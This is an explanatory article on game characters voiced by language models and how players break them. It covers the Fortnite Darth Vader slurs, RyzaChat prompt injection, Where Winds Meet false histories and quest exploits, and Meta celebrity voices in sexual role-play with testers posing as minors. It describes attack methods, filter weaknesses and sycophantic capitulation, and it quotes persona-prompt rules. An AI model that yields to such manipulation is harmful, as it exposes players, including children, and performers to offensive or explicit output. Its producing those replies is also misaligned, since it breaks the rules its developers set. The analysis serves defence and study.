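# Licensed and voiced game characters run by language models: keeping them in character against hostile players

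## How a talking game character works and who answers for its words

A non-player character (NPC) is a video game character that the game controls. For most of video game history, writers scripted everything an NPC could say. In the last few years, some studios have connected NPCs to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that writes a reply one small piece at a time. A player can now speak to a shopkeeper or a villain in ordinary words and hear an answer that nobody wrote beforehand. The developer gives the model a persona, which sets out the character's identity, knowledge, manner and limits, and a synthetic voice reads the model's replies aloud.

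Some of these characters are licensed, meaning that the studio uses them with permission from another company that owns them, the licensor. A licensed character's voice may be a digital replica, a synthetic copy of a real performer's voice. Epic Games announced the best-known example, Darth Vader in its shooter Fortnite, in *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025). Disney is the licensor, and the character has the voice of the late James Earl Jones.

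### One exchange, step by step

An exchange begins when the player holds down a button and talks, as with Vader, or talks into an open microphone. With an open microphone, the software must work out when the player has finished. The common tool is voice activity detection, which, according to *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026), monitors the incoming sound and ends the player's turn when speech stops. The prototype game in *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025) relied on long pauses. With either method, the character may reply before a hesitating player has finished the sentence.

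The game then has to turn the player's speech into a spoken reply. Older systems use three programs in sequence: one turns speech into text, the LLM answers in text, and a third turns the answer into speech. Newer models take in audio and produce audio directly, which saves time and keeps information that a transcript drops, such as tone of voice. Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes a mix of the two in Epic's tool for people who build their own Fortnite games. The model takes the player's audio and writes text, and a voice model from the company ElevenLabs speaks that text. The game can check a written reply before anyone hears it, but a model that answers directly in audio produces no text to check unless the developer adds a transcription step.

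The player's words are a small part of what the model receives. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on such characters and related agents. The most common design combines the persona, the recent conversation, the state of the game world and a set of rules into a single prompt. The persona and rules usually go into the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the player says anything. The game state arrives as a text summary. According to VideoGamer's *You can now talk to Darth Vader in Fortnite*, Vader's included the squad members' names, weapons and eliminations, the distance of the storm that closes in on players, nearby loot, and descriptions of what the player was wearing. The recent conversation has to be sent again each time because the model retains nothing between replies. Epic's tool clears the session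 after each round.

The model therefore works from one long text, part of which the player supplied. A player can exploit this through prompt injection, which is input designed to override the developer's instructions.

Then the model writes. Epic Games explains to its creators that an LLM predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, step by step until the reply is complete. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. For a reply of *n* tokens, t₁ to tₙ:

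P(reply) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

An instruction such as "never swear" is part of the prompt in this formula. It makes a swear word less probable but doesn't remove it from the vocabulary, and the player's own text in the same prompt can raise the probability again. The outcome is also hard to repeat. Mian and colleagues point out that small changes in the context can alter the answer even when the developer sets the model's randomness to zero.

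A character's reply may also change the game. In 15 of the 42 papers, the model could issue commands that the game engine carried out, and Epic's tool lets a reply trigger events in the game. So a player who persuades a character may get a door opened or a quest finished.

A game may have a guardrail, a component outside the persona prompt that checks, blocks or replaces input or output before the character speaks. Epic runs safety layers and filters on top of its model. Most research prototypes have no guardrail. Mian and colleagues found that 37 of the 42 papers they reviewed constrained the character through its prompt, and that only two built a working guardrail. The review left out industry reports, so commercial games may well do better.

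In *Wait for It* (2026), people chatted with a virtual childhood friend in a café, and a chain of Google's speech and language services took about 2.0 seconds on average to answer. The review by Mian and colleagues gives a range of 2.6 to 15 seconds, partly because some of the models were older and slower. In the study with the 15-second delay, 40% of participants complained about the wait. The pressure to answer quickly makes replies harder to check. *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* cut the delay by streaming speech in queued pieces. In such a system, the player can hear the first sentence before the model has finished the last one, so a guardrail that checks the whole reply has to delay all the speech until the reply is complete.

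### Scripted and generated lines

In a scripted game, writers produce a dialogue tree, which is a set of lines with rules for which line follows each choice the player makes. The set is finite, so people can read all of it before release. For a licensed game, those readers include the licensor's staff. In an interview for SCAD District's *Writing Star Wars truthfully*, the narrative director of the Star Wars Jedi games described constant communication with Lucasfilm, the Disney company that makes Star Wars. Lucasfilm's approval of the story outline was the first major narrative milestone on both games. In *From License to Launch*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit advises developers to settle in the licence what the licensor approves, when the studio submits it and how long review takes. Approval can cover scripts, concept art, marketing and content added after launch.

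A licensor cannot give that approval to generated dialogue line by line, because each line does not exist until a player has spoken. It can still review the persona prompt, the voice, the list of forbidden topics and a sample of test conversations. Nobody can read every line afterwards either. Mian and colleagues give the example of a game with a million daily players who each exchange 50 remarks with its characters, for a total of 50 million replies a day. If one reply in a million were unacceptable, that game would produce 50 unacceptable replies daily. A studio also cannot guarantee an age rating for a character that might say almost anything.

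Some designs fall in between. In one system in the review, BPST, an LLM writes several emotional variants of each line before launch, and a simple algorithm picks among them during play. Every line can be inspected, but the player can't converse freely. Only three of the 42 papers describe systems that generate content in advance this way.

### Who has a stake in the words

The studio operates the character and has to act when something goes wrong. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* recounts how Epic answered players and changed the settings when Fortnite's Vader swore. A studio can lose its age rating, its players' trust and the licence. It can also lose money directly, since each reply normally costs a processing fee and a player who spends an evening baiting a character runs up the bill.

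When a licensed character says something offensive, it can damage the reputation of the licensor that owns it. Disney has raised this concern about unlicensed characters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), it told Character.AI, a company whose users make and talk to chatbot characters, that unlicensed versions of its characters were sometimes sexually exploitative and were "extraordinarily damaging Disney's reputation and goodwill". Licensing a character does not remove that worry, and in the United States it adds a duty to supervise the licensee when a trademark is involved. Most character licences are copyright licences, as the textbook chapter *Trademark and Franchise Licensing* explains, but owners increasingly protect characters as trademarks too. In *Dawn Donut v. Hart's Food Stores* (1959), a federal appeals court held that a trademark owner must take reasonable measures to detect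 and prevent misleading uses by its licensees, or risk losing the registration. Because that standard requires only reasonable supervision, a handful of rude replies is very unlikely to cost an owner its trademark, but an owner that never looked at its licensed character's output would be in a weaker position.

The stake is more personal for a performer, or the estate of a dead one, because listeners hear a particular human being. Disney said that it, Lucasfilm and Epic had consulted closely with Jones's family, who said he had always wanted fans to keep experiencing Vader's voice. But the critic in PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* found abuse in the recreated voice disrespectful, whatever rights Jones had signed away. Living performers also have their livelihoods to consider. When Vader was released, AI was the main obstacle in talks to end a strike by American game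 performers.

The suppliers of the model and the voice risk their reputations and their contracts. Press reports on Vader named Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash along with the game. Studios can also replace a supplier. Palumbo's *Fortnite UEFN Gets AI-Powered NPC Conversations* reported that Epic's tool for creators launched on a later Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Epic's documentation, however, describes models that Epic hosts itself. Changing models is a risk for a licensor because a character that behaved well on one model may behave differently on the next.

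That leaves the players, many of them children, and their parents. A child may get an upsetting or dangerous answer from a character they trust. Players under 13, or under the age of digital consent where that is higher, needed a parent's permission to talk to Vader, and Disney said that Epic would not store audio or transcripts. A parent who gives permission therefore has no record of the conversation to read afterwards. The same privacy rule leaves outsiders with little evidence. In its tool for creators, Epic receives a text log when a player reports a reply, but the public mostly learns of bad replies from clips that players choose to post.

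### Harmful, off-brand, out of character

These parties do not all object to the same things. Suppose a studio licenses Captain Brine, a vain ghost pirate from a series of family films set in the 1720s. He mocks everyone and cannot read.

A player tells Brine that she wants to be thinner before a school trip. Brine replies, with swagger, that a true sailor lives on nothing but water for a week. The reply is *harmful*, meaning it could injure the person who hears it. It also sounds exactly like Brine, so a test that checks only tone and vocabulary would pass it.

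Another player asks which of the Captain Brine films is the worst. "The third," says Brine. "I have robbed widows more honestly than that picture robbed its audience." The joke is harmless and in character, but the films' owner would never have approved it. A reply is *off-brand* if it breaks no safety rule but the licensor would not accept it from the character. General safety filters are not designed to stop such replies, because the objection is commercial and specific to one owner.

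A third player is lost, and Brine, who cannot read, reads a signpost aloud to help. The reply is *out of character*, something the character as written would not or could not say, but it is harmless and useful enough that a licensor might let it pass.

A single reply can fail in more than one way. If Brine repeats a slur, the reply is both offensive and out of character for a family-film pirate. Out-of-character replies can also be hard to spot. Where Winds Meet, a Chinese martial-arts game from Everstone Studio, has LLM-driven characters in a medieval setting. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* reported that when a player asked one of them for a recipe with ketchup and potatoes, the character suggested frying the potatoes and added that ketchup "wasn't available during the Song dynasty". The remark about ketchup is historically accurate, but only someone looking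 back from a later century could make it.

### Why players attack

Much of this hostile behavior is play. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who try to make language models misbehave, lists curiosity, fun and concern about the technology among their motives. Many interviewees also mentioned social credit, and one recalled a post of a silly ChatGPT rewrite that reached about 100,000 people. Some treated the activity as a game with a known objective. One set such games as challenges for friends and family, which suggests that starting takes little skill. The interviewees were not targeting game characters in particular, but players of Where Winds Meet describe a similar impulse. One asked on Reddit whether anybody else had broken a certain character "just to see if you could", after convincing him that the player was pregnant with his child.

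Other players want something from the character. Some want sexual role-play, and Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways To Screw* (2025) printed a mild example in which the character went along with every cue. Others want an advantage in the game. Kotaku also described a player who finished a quest without doing what it required, by turning each of the character's statements back into a question. That player had no wish to embarrass anyone, and a filter for offensive language would not have blocked anything.

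Mian and colleagues cite a study that found that players of Vaudeville, a mystery game with LLM-driven suspects, shared working exploits. A trick that took one player an hour to discover may therefore take the next player a few seconds to repeat.

A famous voice makes provoking a character more rewarding. A clip of an unknown guard swearing means little to anyone outside the game, but millions of people who have never opened Fortnite recognise Darth Vader within a word or two. The joke is the contrast between the character they know and what they are hearing, and a good replica makes it sound as though the actor really said it. This is an interpretation of the press coverage, not a measured effect, though the PC Gamer article on Where Winds Meet drew the same contrast. It noted that the game's characters had no legendary dead actor behind them, and its writer had seen nothing there as bad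 as the Vader affair. Game File observed that people testing what Vader would say may be effective marketing for Fortnite, but may also endanger whatever Epic has promised its commercial partners. In one widely shared clip, Vader belittled a licensed Jeep.

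## What players have made game characters say

The Jeep clip was mild compared with what players got Vader to say on his first morning in the game. His case is the best documented of its kind, and the only one that outsiders can follow almost hour by hour.

### Darth Vader's first morning

Epic Games introduced the talking Darth Vader on 16 May 2025 as an "experimental feature". He was a boss on the Fortnite map, and members of the first squad to recruit him could take turns speaking to him. Epic suggested asking about the Force, the Empire or a plan for the last circle of the storm. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his answers, and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 voiced them as James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. According to Kotaku, Jones had earlier signed rights to his voice over to Lucasfilm. Disney promised to focus on "transparency, consent, and safety" and listed its intellectual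 property among the things the design would protect.

The update went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time, according to PC Gamer. By 8:30, people on X were sharing a clip of the streamer Loserfruit swearing at Vader while asking him about his food. After a pause, Vader repeated two of the words and told her that "such vulgarity does not become you". Her squad laughed. About 40 minutes later, another user posted a clip in which Vader says a homophobic slur. At 11:19, Epic announced that it had "pushed a hotfix immediately" (a hotfix is a change made to a live game without waiting for the next scheduled update).

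Players also got Vader to discuss pornography, a viral sexual joke and the criminal allegations against a well-known rapper, according to PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025). Other exchanges were only silly. GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) described a clip in which players brought up skibidi toilets, from an absurd online video series popular with children, and Vader asked, "are they some new form of Rebel Alliance?" Lucasfilm would probably never have approved the line, but it was rather good improvisation. Vader stayed in character by taking something from outside his universe for a threat to the Empire.

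Vader is known to have had three kinds of protection that day: rules about what he could say, a parental setting and player reports. Only the rules could stop a bad line before somebody heard it, and the published versions of them come from leaks, not from Epic. GamesRadar relayed a list from Hypex, an account known for Fortnite leaks, under which Vader had to avoid terrorism and sexual or romantic language and "never say or repeat any offensive word". Taylor-Hill's *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* adds, without giving a source, that he could not mention V-Bucks (the game's paid currency), discuss harming children or repeat too many lines from Disney and Star Wars media. The parental setting stopped a child from speaking to Vader or hearing him at all, which matters because a squadmate may be the one provoking him. Any player could also report a reply.

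Epic also said, in a statement printed by GamesRadar, that it had pushed the hotfix "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game". PC Gamer's timeline doesn't contradict this, because Epic could have changed the game well before it announced the change. But the timeline doesn't show which event Epic counted the 30 minutes from. The swearing clip was circulating almost three hours before the 11:19 post, and the slur clip about two hours before it. GamesRadar took the statement to be about the swearing.

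Epic posted a narrower statement under the slur clip itself. PinkNews quoted Epic as saying that Vader "was replying to the player's prompt around 'carcinogens'" and that the company had changed the game "so he should not respond that way". Epic was describing a fix to Vader's answer to one sort of question, and did not claim to have found or removed a general weakness.

### What the clips establish

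The swearing clip is easier to interpret because viewers can hear both the question and the answer. Loserfruit swore, and Vader quoted her to express disapproval. Taylor-Hill described the day's exploits as jailbreaking, meaning tricks that get a model past its restrictions, but the word fits this exchange poorly because Loserfruit didn't claim a false identity or tell the character to ignore instructions.

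If the leaked rule is genuine, that reply broke it, since the rule covered repeating offensive words as well as saying them. The reply also sounded like Vader. The persona's writers presumably wanted a haughty villain who corrects an inferior's language, and quoting the offensive word is a natural way to correct it. The persona conflicted with the rule, and a written rule only makes a word less likely, so the word can still appear.

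GamesRadar declined to link to the clip of Vader using a slur, and warned that it was unclear how the players had produced the word or whether somebody had edited the recording. The recording is probably genuine, because Epic would hardly have announced a fix if it suspected a forgery. PC Gamer inferred the method from Vader's phrase "the lexicon of carcinogens". The players had apparently asked about regional slang, in which a word that is innocent in one country can be a slur in another. Epic's mention of carcinogens supports that reading. If it is right, nobody asked Vader to insult anyone, and the model may well have handled the exchange as a harmless question about vocabulary.

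Other claims have weaker support. PinkNews reported racist as well as homophobic slurs, but none of the examples it listed is racist. Dark Horizons (2025) repeated another site's list of remarks that Vader allegedly made on the first day, which included threats, comments about a female fighting-game character's body, and insults to languages other than English. According to the same list, Vader killed players on his own side because they called him by a suggestive nickname. That would be a more serious fault than any rude remark, because it would mean that what players said had changed whom the character attacked. The claim may be true, but a second-hand list is weak evidence for it.

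Outlets also inferred what was to blame. PC Gamer joked that Google's model was no match for players who ask a chatbot about British slang, and treated the incident as proof that generative AI is unreliable. But listeners can't tell from the audio which component was at fault. Vader's words depended on Epic's persona prompt, Google's model and whatever checks Epic ran on the text before the voice model read it aloud, and any of the three might have prevented the slur.

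### Why blocking a word leaves the cause in place

None of these reports describes what Epic's engineers changed. The engineers may have added a sentence to the prompt, blocked a topic or added a word to a blocklist. Blocking a word is the simplest fix, but the way a model writes limits its effect.

Take some invented numbers. After a certain question, a model gives one slur a probability of 0.30, a second offensive word 0.20, and all harmless continuations together 0.50. The developer now bans the slur at the moment when the software picks the next word. The probabilities that remain must still add up to one, so the software divides each of them by what is left:

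P′(word) = P(word) / (1 − P(banned word))

The probability of the second offensive word rises from 0.20 to 0.20 / 0.70, or about 0.29. The chance of an offensive answer has fallen from 0.50 to 0.29, but the same question can still produce one, now with a word that isn't on any list. A filter that replaces the whole reply with a stock line avoids this shift, but only when the reply contains a listed word.

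In both designs the model still interprets the player's question as it did before. If it treats a request for slang as an innocent question about vocabulary, it will do the same with the next slang word, or with the same word in another language. The developer has removed one result of that reading but not its cause, because a short list of words contains no information about how to recognise that a question is a trap.

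Speech makes filtering harder because a name can look ordinary in writing but sound obscene when spoken. According to PC Gamer, there was evidence that players also got Vader to say a made-up name of this kind, which is an old prank. A list of forbidden spellings misses such a name because each written word in it is harmless.

A quick block was still worth making. Once a huge audience has learned a question from a clip, that question becomes the most likely attack for the next few days, so blocking it prevents many repetitions. It also gives the studio something definite to tell the licensor. But the block could not support Epic's assurance that "this shouldn't happen again" if "this" meant more than that particular exchange. Taylor-Hill reported after Epic's reply to the slur clip that players were still finding workarounds.

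Epic patched Vader rather than withdrawing him. About 10 million players engaged with him during his limited time in the game, according to WN Hub's *Tim Sweeney refutes allegations that insiders at Epic have criticized Disney* (2025). The performers' union SAG-AFTRA filed a labour charge over the use of AI for the part. The effect on Disney, the licensor, is less clear. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that moderation problems and legal concerns had made Disney hesitant about AI tools and user-made content, and that work on a $1.5 billion Disney universe inside Fortnite had slowed. Epic disputed the slowdown, according to Dexerto's *Epic disputes Disney Fortnite slowdown after Darth Vader AI incident*.

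Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, objected in particular to a line about slow approvals at Disney. In Video Games Chronicle's *‘The anonymous quote is BS’*, he said collaborations such as Vader move at around ten times the usual speed for media companies. His reply addresses the complaint about delay, but not whether the clips made Disney more cautious afterwards. Epic went on to launch its voice tool for creators in April 2026, with new rules, according to Outlook Respawn's *Epic Launches AI Voice NPCs & Disney Shooter in Fortnite UEFN* (2026).

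### Ryza, a character built with her owner's help

The Vader incident may have happened partly because Epic did little to adapt a general-purpose model to the character. A Japanese phone game released in August 2026 suggests this isn't the full explanation, because its developers did much more to build their character into the system.

In RyzaChat, players talk with Reisalin "Ryza" Stout, the alchemist heroine of Koei Tecmo's Atelier Ryza series. The startup SpiralAI developed the game with Gust, the Koei Tecmo studio behind the series. SpiralAI further trained publicly available base models on the series' scripts and reference materials (Automaton West, *Atelier Ryza “AI chat RPG” announced*). The resulting model, SpiralLLM, writes Ryza's lines. SpiralAI built her synthetic voice from new recordings by her original voice actress, Yuri Noguchi. Gust supervised the characters and setting,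 human artists drew the pictures, and SpiralAI promised royalties to the illustrators, voice actors and rights owners. The team presented all this as an ethical use of AI and said it would not train future models on players' chats (Haddick, 2026, *Atelier Just Turned One Of Its Most Popular RPG Protagonists*).

The game's developers postponed its release by a week to add servers because so many people had registered in advance. It came out in Japan on 25 August (Đorđe P, *Atelier Ryza AI chat RPG surprise-launches in Japan after delay*), and three days later SpiralAI was warning its players.

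*Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* (Zotomayor, 2026) reports that SpiralAI confirmed users had used prompt injection to get replies that Ryza would not normally give, including out-of-character, explicit and harmful content. The company said this broke Article 8, Section 1 of its terms of service, which forbids infringing intellectual property rights by acts such as getting around technical restrictions or using generated messages for obscene purposes. It asked players to read the terms and stop, and announced "appropriate action in coordination with the relevant authorities" for serious and malicious cases.

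The statement also said that some users had extracted character art and voice clips from the game's files, which SpiralAI treated as forbidden reverse engineering. Others had circulated pictures and videos of Ryza that resembled the game's own. SpiralAI suspected that these were AI-generated and said that its developers had made none of them. For a voice actress, the extracted clips may be a worse problem than a bad reply. The reply ends with the conversation, but anyone with clean recordings can try to build another copy of her voice outside the app's rules.

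Epic publicly responded to the Vader clips with a fix. According to Zotomayor's report, SpiralAI responded to misuse of its character with a warning to users, with no mention of a technical fix. A warning may deter people who have a paid account they don't want to lose, but it doesn't change the model. The clause SpiralAI chose also treats an obscene conversation as an offence against the owner's property, which is an odd way to describe something a player may have done alone on a phone and shown to nobody. Conversations that people posted publicly are a clearer case of such an offence.

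The boundary was also less obvious to players than it was with Vader. Besides quests, RyzaChat has a free chat mode for befriending Ryza and an ASMR mode in which she whispers to the listener. Haddick reported that subscribers get exclusive costumes, including bikinis, and that players who use up their free allowance must pay to keep chatting. The app is designed for some intimacy, but only up to a limit. A player who gradually passes that limit during a long flirtation may get the same explicit reply as one who writes a message to defeat the restrictions, but only the second is trying to override them. SpiralAI called the conduct it condemned prompt injection. Zotomayor quotes none of the conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that conduct involved deliberate override attempts.

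SpiralAI, the company that ran the service, confirmed the problem, which is better evidence than a clip from a stranger. Ryza's replies went out of bounds within a week, even though the model was trained on the character's own scripts, the actress had consented and the character's owner supervised. These measures may have made failures rarer, but SpiralAI gave no count, and nobody has published a comparison with a model that lacked that training in the same app.

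### Suspects who confess

Players were breaking such characters for an audience before either case. Bumblebee Studios released Vaudeville, a murder mystery, on 30 June 2023. According to Know Your Meme's *Vaudeville (Video Game)* (2023), the YouTuber Cr1tikal tried to break the suspects in a video that drew more than 2.4 million views in eight days. A week after that video appeared, VideoGameDunkey got the game's townspeople to announce that awaited video games were about to come out, and his video drew 1.2 million views within a day. The evidence that players passed working exploits to one another is the study that Mian and colleagues cite. View counts can't confirm that sharing, but they suggest how widely a trick might spread.

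Vaudeville had few safeguards against players who tried to make its characters say unwanted things. In Epic Games Store's *What is Vaudeville?*, the developer says that Meta's Llama 3 writes the dialogue and that "the model's own filters" and the developer's prompts moderate it. Players can report unwanted content by e-mail. Llama 3 was released in 2024, so the suspects that the YouTubers baited in 2023 must have run on a different model, and their behavior then is a poor guide to their behavior later. Bumblebee owned the characters, so there was no licensor to object.

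In a detective game, a suspect who gives in too easily does more damage than one who swears, because the player's whole task is to break down the suspect's resistance. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) reports a controlled comparison between suspects that relied on a language model alone and suspects whose knowledge the designers had arranged in a structured tree. Ten sessions with the model-only suspects ended in a confession. To check whether players had learned tricks from the other version, the researchers sorted the ten by which version each player had met first. In both groups, players had forced confessions without doing the investigation meant to lead up to them.

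Only two players addressed the suspect as an AI and told it to disregard its constraints, and both had started with the structured version. Players who face a stubborn suspect may learn to attack the model behind the character, but two players are too few to show this. The study also includes an example of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with whatever the user asserts, in which the player opened by claiming to be someone the suspect would know.

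The study also recorded a failure that nobody provoked. A player asked a suspect where he had been at the time of the crime, one of the most ordinary questions in a mystery game. The suspect made up an errand and a depot that did not exist in the game, and the player investigated the false lead. Nobody would post that exchange for laughs, but it harmed the player's mystery as much as a forced confession would have.

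### False histories in Where Winds Meet

Where Winds Meet, a bigger game, has many examples of characters who just as readily accept what a player says. Its international release in November 2025 has drawn 15 million players, according to The World of Chinese. In a Reddit post quoted by PC Gamer, the player who had persuaded the character Zhao Dali of a pregnancy went on to demand child support and then announced that the child had died. Zhao Dali reacted to each event as though it had happened.

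PC Gamer noted that the game is meant to keep some things out of its medieval world, such as ketchup and Beijing's airport. Yet Zhao Dali accepted a player's claim that he had a child, whom the writers of a scripted game would have had to invent first. A likely explanation is that the model has learned a great deal about which foods existed in Song dynasty China, and a claim about ketchup conflicts with it. Its training included nothing about Zhao Dali's private life. Unless the studio's prompt specifies that he has no child, the player's statement is the only information on the subject, and the model continues from it, as it does with any text.

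Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) describes a sexual role-play that followed the same pattern. Commenters gathered that the player began by telling the character that her husband was dead. The player then typed stage directions for sounds and actions, and the character answered with her own. Moderators of the game's Reddit forum removed a screenshot of the exchange, but Kotaku later obtained it and found it fairly tame. The character's lines read as an obliging performance of a role that the player had written.

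The studio could hardly have missed the quest exploit. The player who had answered each of a character's statements with a question named the trick after another game series and posted it on Reddit, where two gaming sites found it. Commenters guessed that it worked because the game used a weaker model than ChatGPT. To stop it, a studio would have to change how the game decides that a quest is complete, for example by requiring an event in the game world as well as a satisfactory conversation.

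PC Gamer and Kotaku reported no response from Everstone, which has no outside licensor to answer to. They also described no slurs, which may be because the safeguards were better or only because players had less to gain from trying to elicit them.

### Licensed voices at Meta

Outside games, Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can speak in the voices of celebrities. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (April 2025) reported that Meta had made deals worth up to seven figures with performers including Kristen Bell, Judi Dench and John Cena. People familiar with the deals said Meta had assured the performers it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations.

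The newspaper had heard that Meta staff were worried, and over several months its reporters held hundreds of test conversations, posing as users of different ages. Bots with celebrity voices engaged in sexual role-play as readily as the others. One of them, speaking as Cena, did so with a tester who had identified herself as a 14-year-old girl. Meta AI often refused at first or suggested something innocent, but the testers regularly got past this by steering it back to the earlier scene. In another test, the bot narrated Cena's arrest for a sexual offence and the collapse of his wrestling career.

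Some of the bots also talked about romantic encounters while speaking as characters the actors had played. The bot with Bell's voice spoke as Princess Anna from Disney's *Frozen*. Disney said that it would never "authorize Meta to feature our characters in inappropriate scenarios" and demanded that Meta stop. Meta had a deal for Bell's voice, but Bell could not have licensed Anna, because Disney owns the character. A model trained on text about *Frozen* can connect the voice to Anna when asked, and listeners who recognise the voice will partly make that connection themselves. Anyone who licenses a well-known voice therefore has to consider every famous role associated with it.

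According to the Journal's sources, Meta had loosened its limits after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the bots were too cautious, and had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. It relaxed these limits while promising performers that it would restrict how their voices were used. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. The sexual talk was thus partly a product decision. The rest looks like ordinary unreliability in the model. An employee's internal note described tests in which the AI broke its rules "within a few prompts" even though the user had given an age of 13. In Vader's case, every report describes the company as trying to prevent what happened.

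Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, and a spokesman said the scenario was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The company still barred accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI and sharply limited explicit audio in the licensed voices. It limited the audio soon after the newspaper shared its findings, which suggests that it could have set a stricter limit earlier. A group of US attorneys general later asked Meta, among other things, whether it had removed safeguards on purpose, according to the Alaska Department of Law.

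### No failure rate

Meta's defence was in effect a claim about frequency, but Meta gave no number. The Journal gave none either, saying only "often" and "regularly". The game cases also lack figures, and frequency is even harder to judge there because most of the evidence consists of clips and screenshots that players chose to publish.

To know how often a character fails, one would need three quantities. Let *a* be the share of conversations in which the player attacks, *s* the share of those attacks that succeed, and *r* the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong with no attack at all. Then

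overall failure rate = a × s + (1 − a) × r

A genuine clip of a successful attack proves that *s* is greater than zero. It doesn't show how large *s* is, because people seldom post attempts that the character refused. It also provides no information about *a* or *r*.

Large audiences make the clips even less informative about failure rates. If each of Vader's 10 million players had an independent one-in-a-million chance of drawing an unacceptable reply, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. A character that failed with one player in ten would also have produced clips on its first morning. The clips are compatible with both rates, and so is how quickly they appeared, given that skilled streamers were among the first to try. Epic could have counted failures as they happened, but by Disney's account it kept no audio or transcripts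 to count afterwards.

Selection also distorts which kinds of failure people hear about. People talk about a famous voice saying a forbidden word, but not about a character inventing a depot or a conversation going well. PC Gamer observed that some Where Winds Meet players who role-played in earnest seemed pleased with the characters, but they are presumably less visible than the players demanding child support. Forgery is a further worry. The imitation pictures of Ryza suggest this, and others can also imitate a studio's synthetic voice. Research has not yet filled the gap, as Mian and colleagues found no shared benchmark for comparing how believable or coherent such characters are.

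An incident can show that a particular set of safeguards let a particular reply through. One authentic case may be enough for a licensor who has promised a performer's family that something will never happen. The table lists the cases by who owned what.

| Character | Rights holder | Voice | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader, Fortnite (May 2025) | Disney | Digital replica of James Earl Jones | Swearing, a homophobic slur, sexual and off-brand topics | Hotfixes the same day; character stayed in the game |
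| Ryza, RyzaChat (August 2026) | Koei Tecmo | Synthetic voice from new recordings by Yuri Noguchi | Explicit, harmful and out-of-character replies; extraction of art and voice clips | Warning under the terms of service; threat of action in serious cases |
| Suspects, Vaudeville (from June 2023) | Bumblebee Studios | No performer named in the reports | Players broke the fiction on video and shared exploits | Model's own filters, prompts and an e-mail address for complaints |
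| Townspeople, Where Winds Meet (late 2025) | Everstone Studio | No performer named in the reports | False histories, sexual role-play, quests finished by a verbal trick | None reported from the studio |
| Meta AI with celebrity voices (April 2025; not a game) | Performers for their voices; Disney for Princess Anna | Kristen Bell, Judi Dench, John Cena and others | Sexual role-play, including with testers posing as minors; unauthorised use of a Disney character | Block for minors' accounts; limits on explicit audio in licensed voices |

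## Writing the character into the prompt, and why it slips

The way developers build characters helps explain why they fail. Most developers start by describing the character in a prompt. This persona prompt costs almost nothing, a writer can change it in minutes, and it works on any language model.

### What goes into a persona prompt

Epic Games advises creators to divide a persona into sections such as identity, origin, motivations, dialogue and gameplay. It recommends keeping descriptions short and specific and repeating essential facts. Sample lines and catchphrases give the model a tone and rhythm to copy. The persona tool has separate fields for who the character is and what the character knows, as Epic Games' *Create a Persona in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* shows.

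Research prototypes use similar templates. The template in *Model Fusion with Multi-LoRA Inference for Tool-Enhanced Game Dialogue Agents* (2025) has slots for the role's rules, the time and weather, the character, the game world, relevant items and the conversation so far. Its instructions cap replies at 64 words and ban stage directions, which a synthetic voice would otherwise read aloud. The prompt in *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025) restricts the character's understanding to the supplied world description and includes the instruction "NEVER, under any circumstances, break character."

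A licensed character also needs a list of subjects to avoid and a way of avoiding them. "I can't discuss that" protects the brand but sounds like a helpline, so the writer has to supply refusals in the character's own voice. Captain Brine, the invented ghost pirate who cannot read, might have a prompt like this:

> You are Captain Brine, a ghost. The year is 1726. You want your stolen hat back, and you want to be admired. You speak in short, boastful sentences and mock everyone's seamanship, with lines such as "I have sunk better ships by sneezing" and "Admire me quietly, I am thinking." You know the harbour, the tides and your crew. You cannot read, you know nothing of later centuries, and you do not know who took your hat. Never swear or mock a player's body, family or origins. If someone mentions a thing you could not know, mistake it for something at sea. If someone is rude, insult their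 sailing and return to the hat.

Suppose a player meets Brine on a dock and asks how to make her phone battery last longer. The game sends the model the persona, a line about the dock and her question. The model's training text contained many helpful answers to that question, so advice to dim the screen starts out quite likely, and the persona has to outweigh it. If it does, Brine might say, "My battery had twelve guns and lasted until a Frenchman found it. Have you seen my hat?" If it only partly does, he tells her to dim her screen, matey, keeping his accent but giving advice that a man of 1726 couldn't know.

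The player then calls Brine a chatbot in a hat, tells him to talk normally and demands the name of the thief. The prompt now includes the first exchange, and the joke about the battery helps because it is another example of how Brine talks. If he had given advice about the screen instead, the model would have had that as an example. A good reply follows the persona's rule about rudeness: "In a hat? Madam, if I were in a hat, you would be swabbing my deck already." But the player's message is a clear instruction, it comes last, and the model is trained to do what users ask. A weaker reply apologises, drops the voice and may also give the thief's name if it appears anywhere in the prompt.

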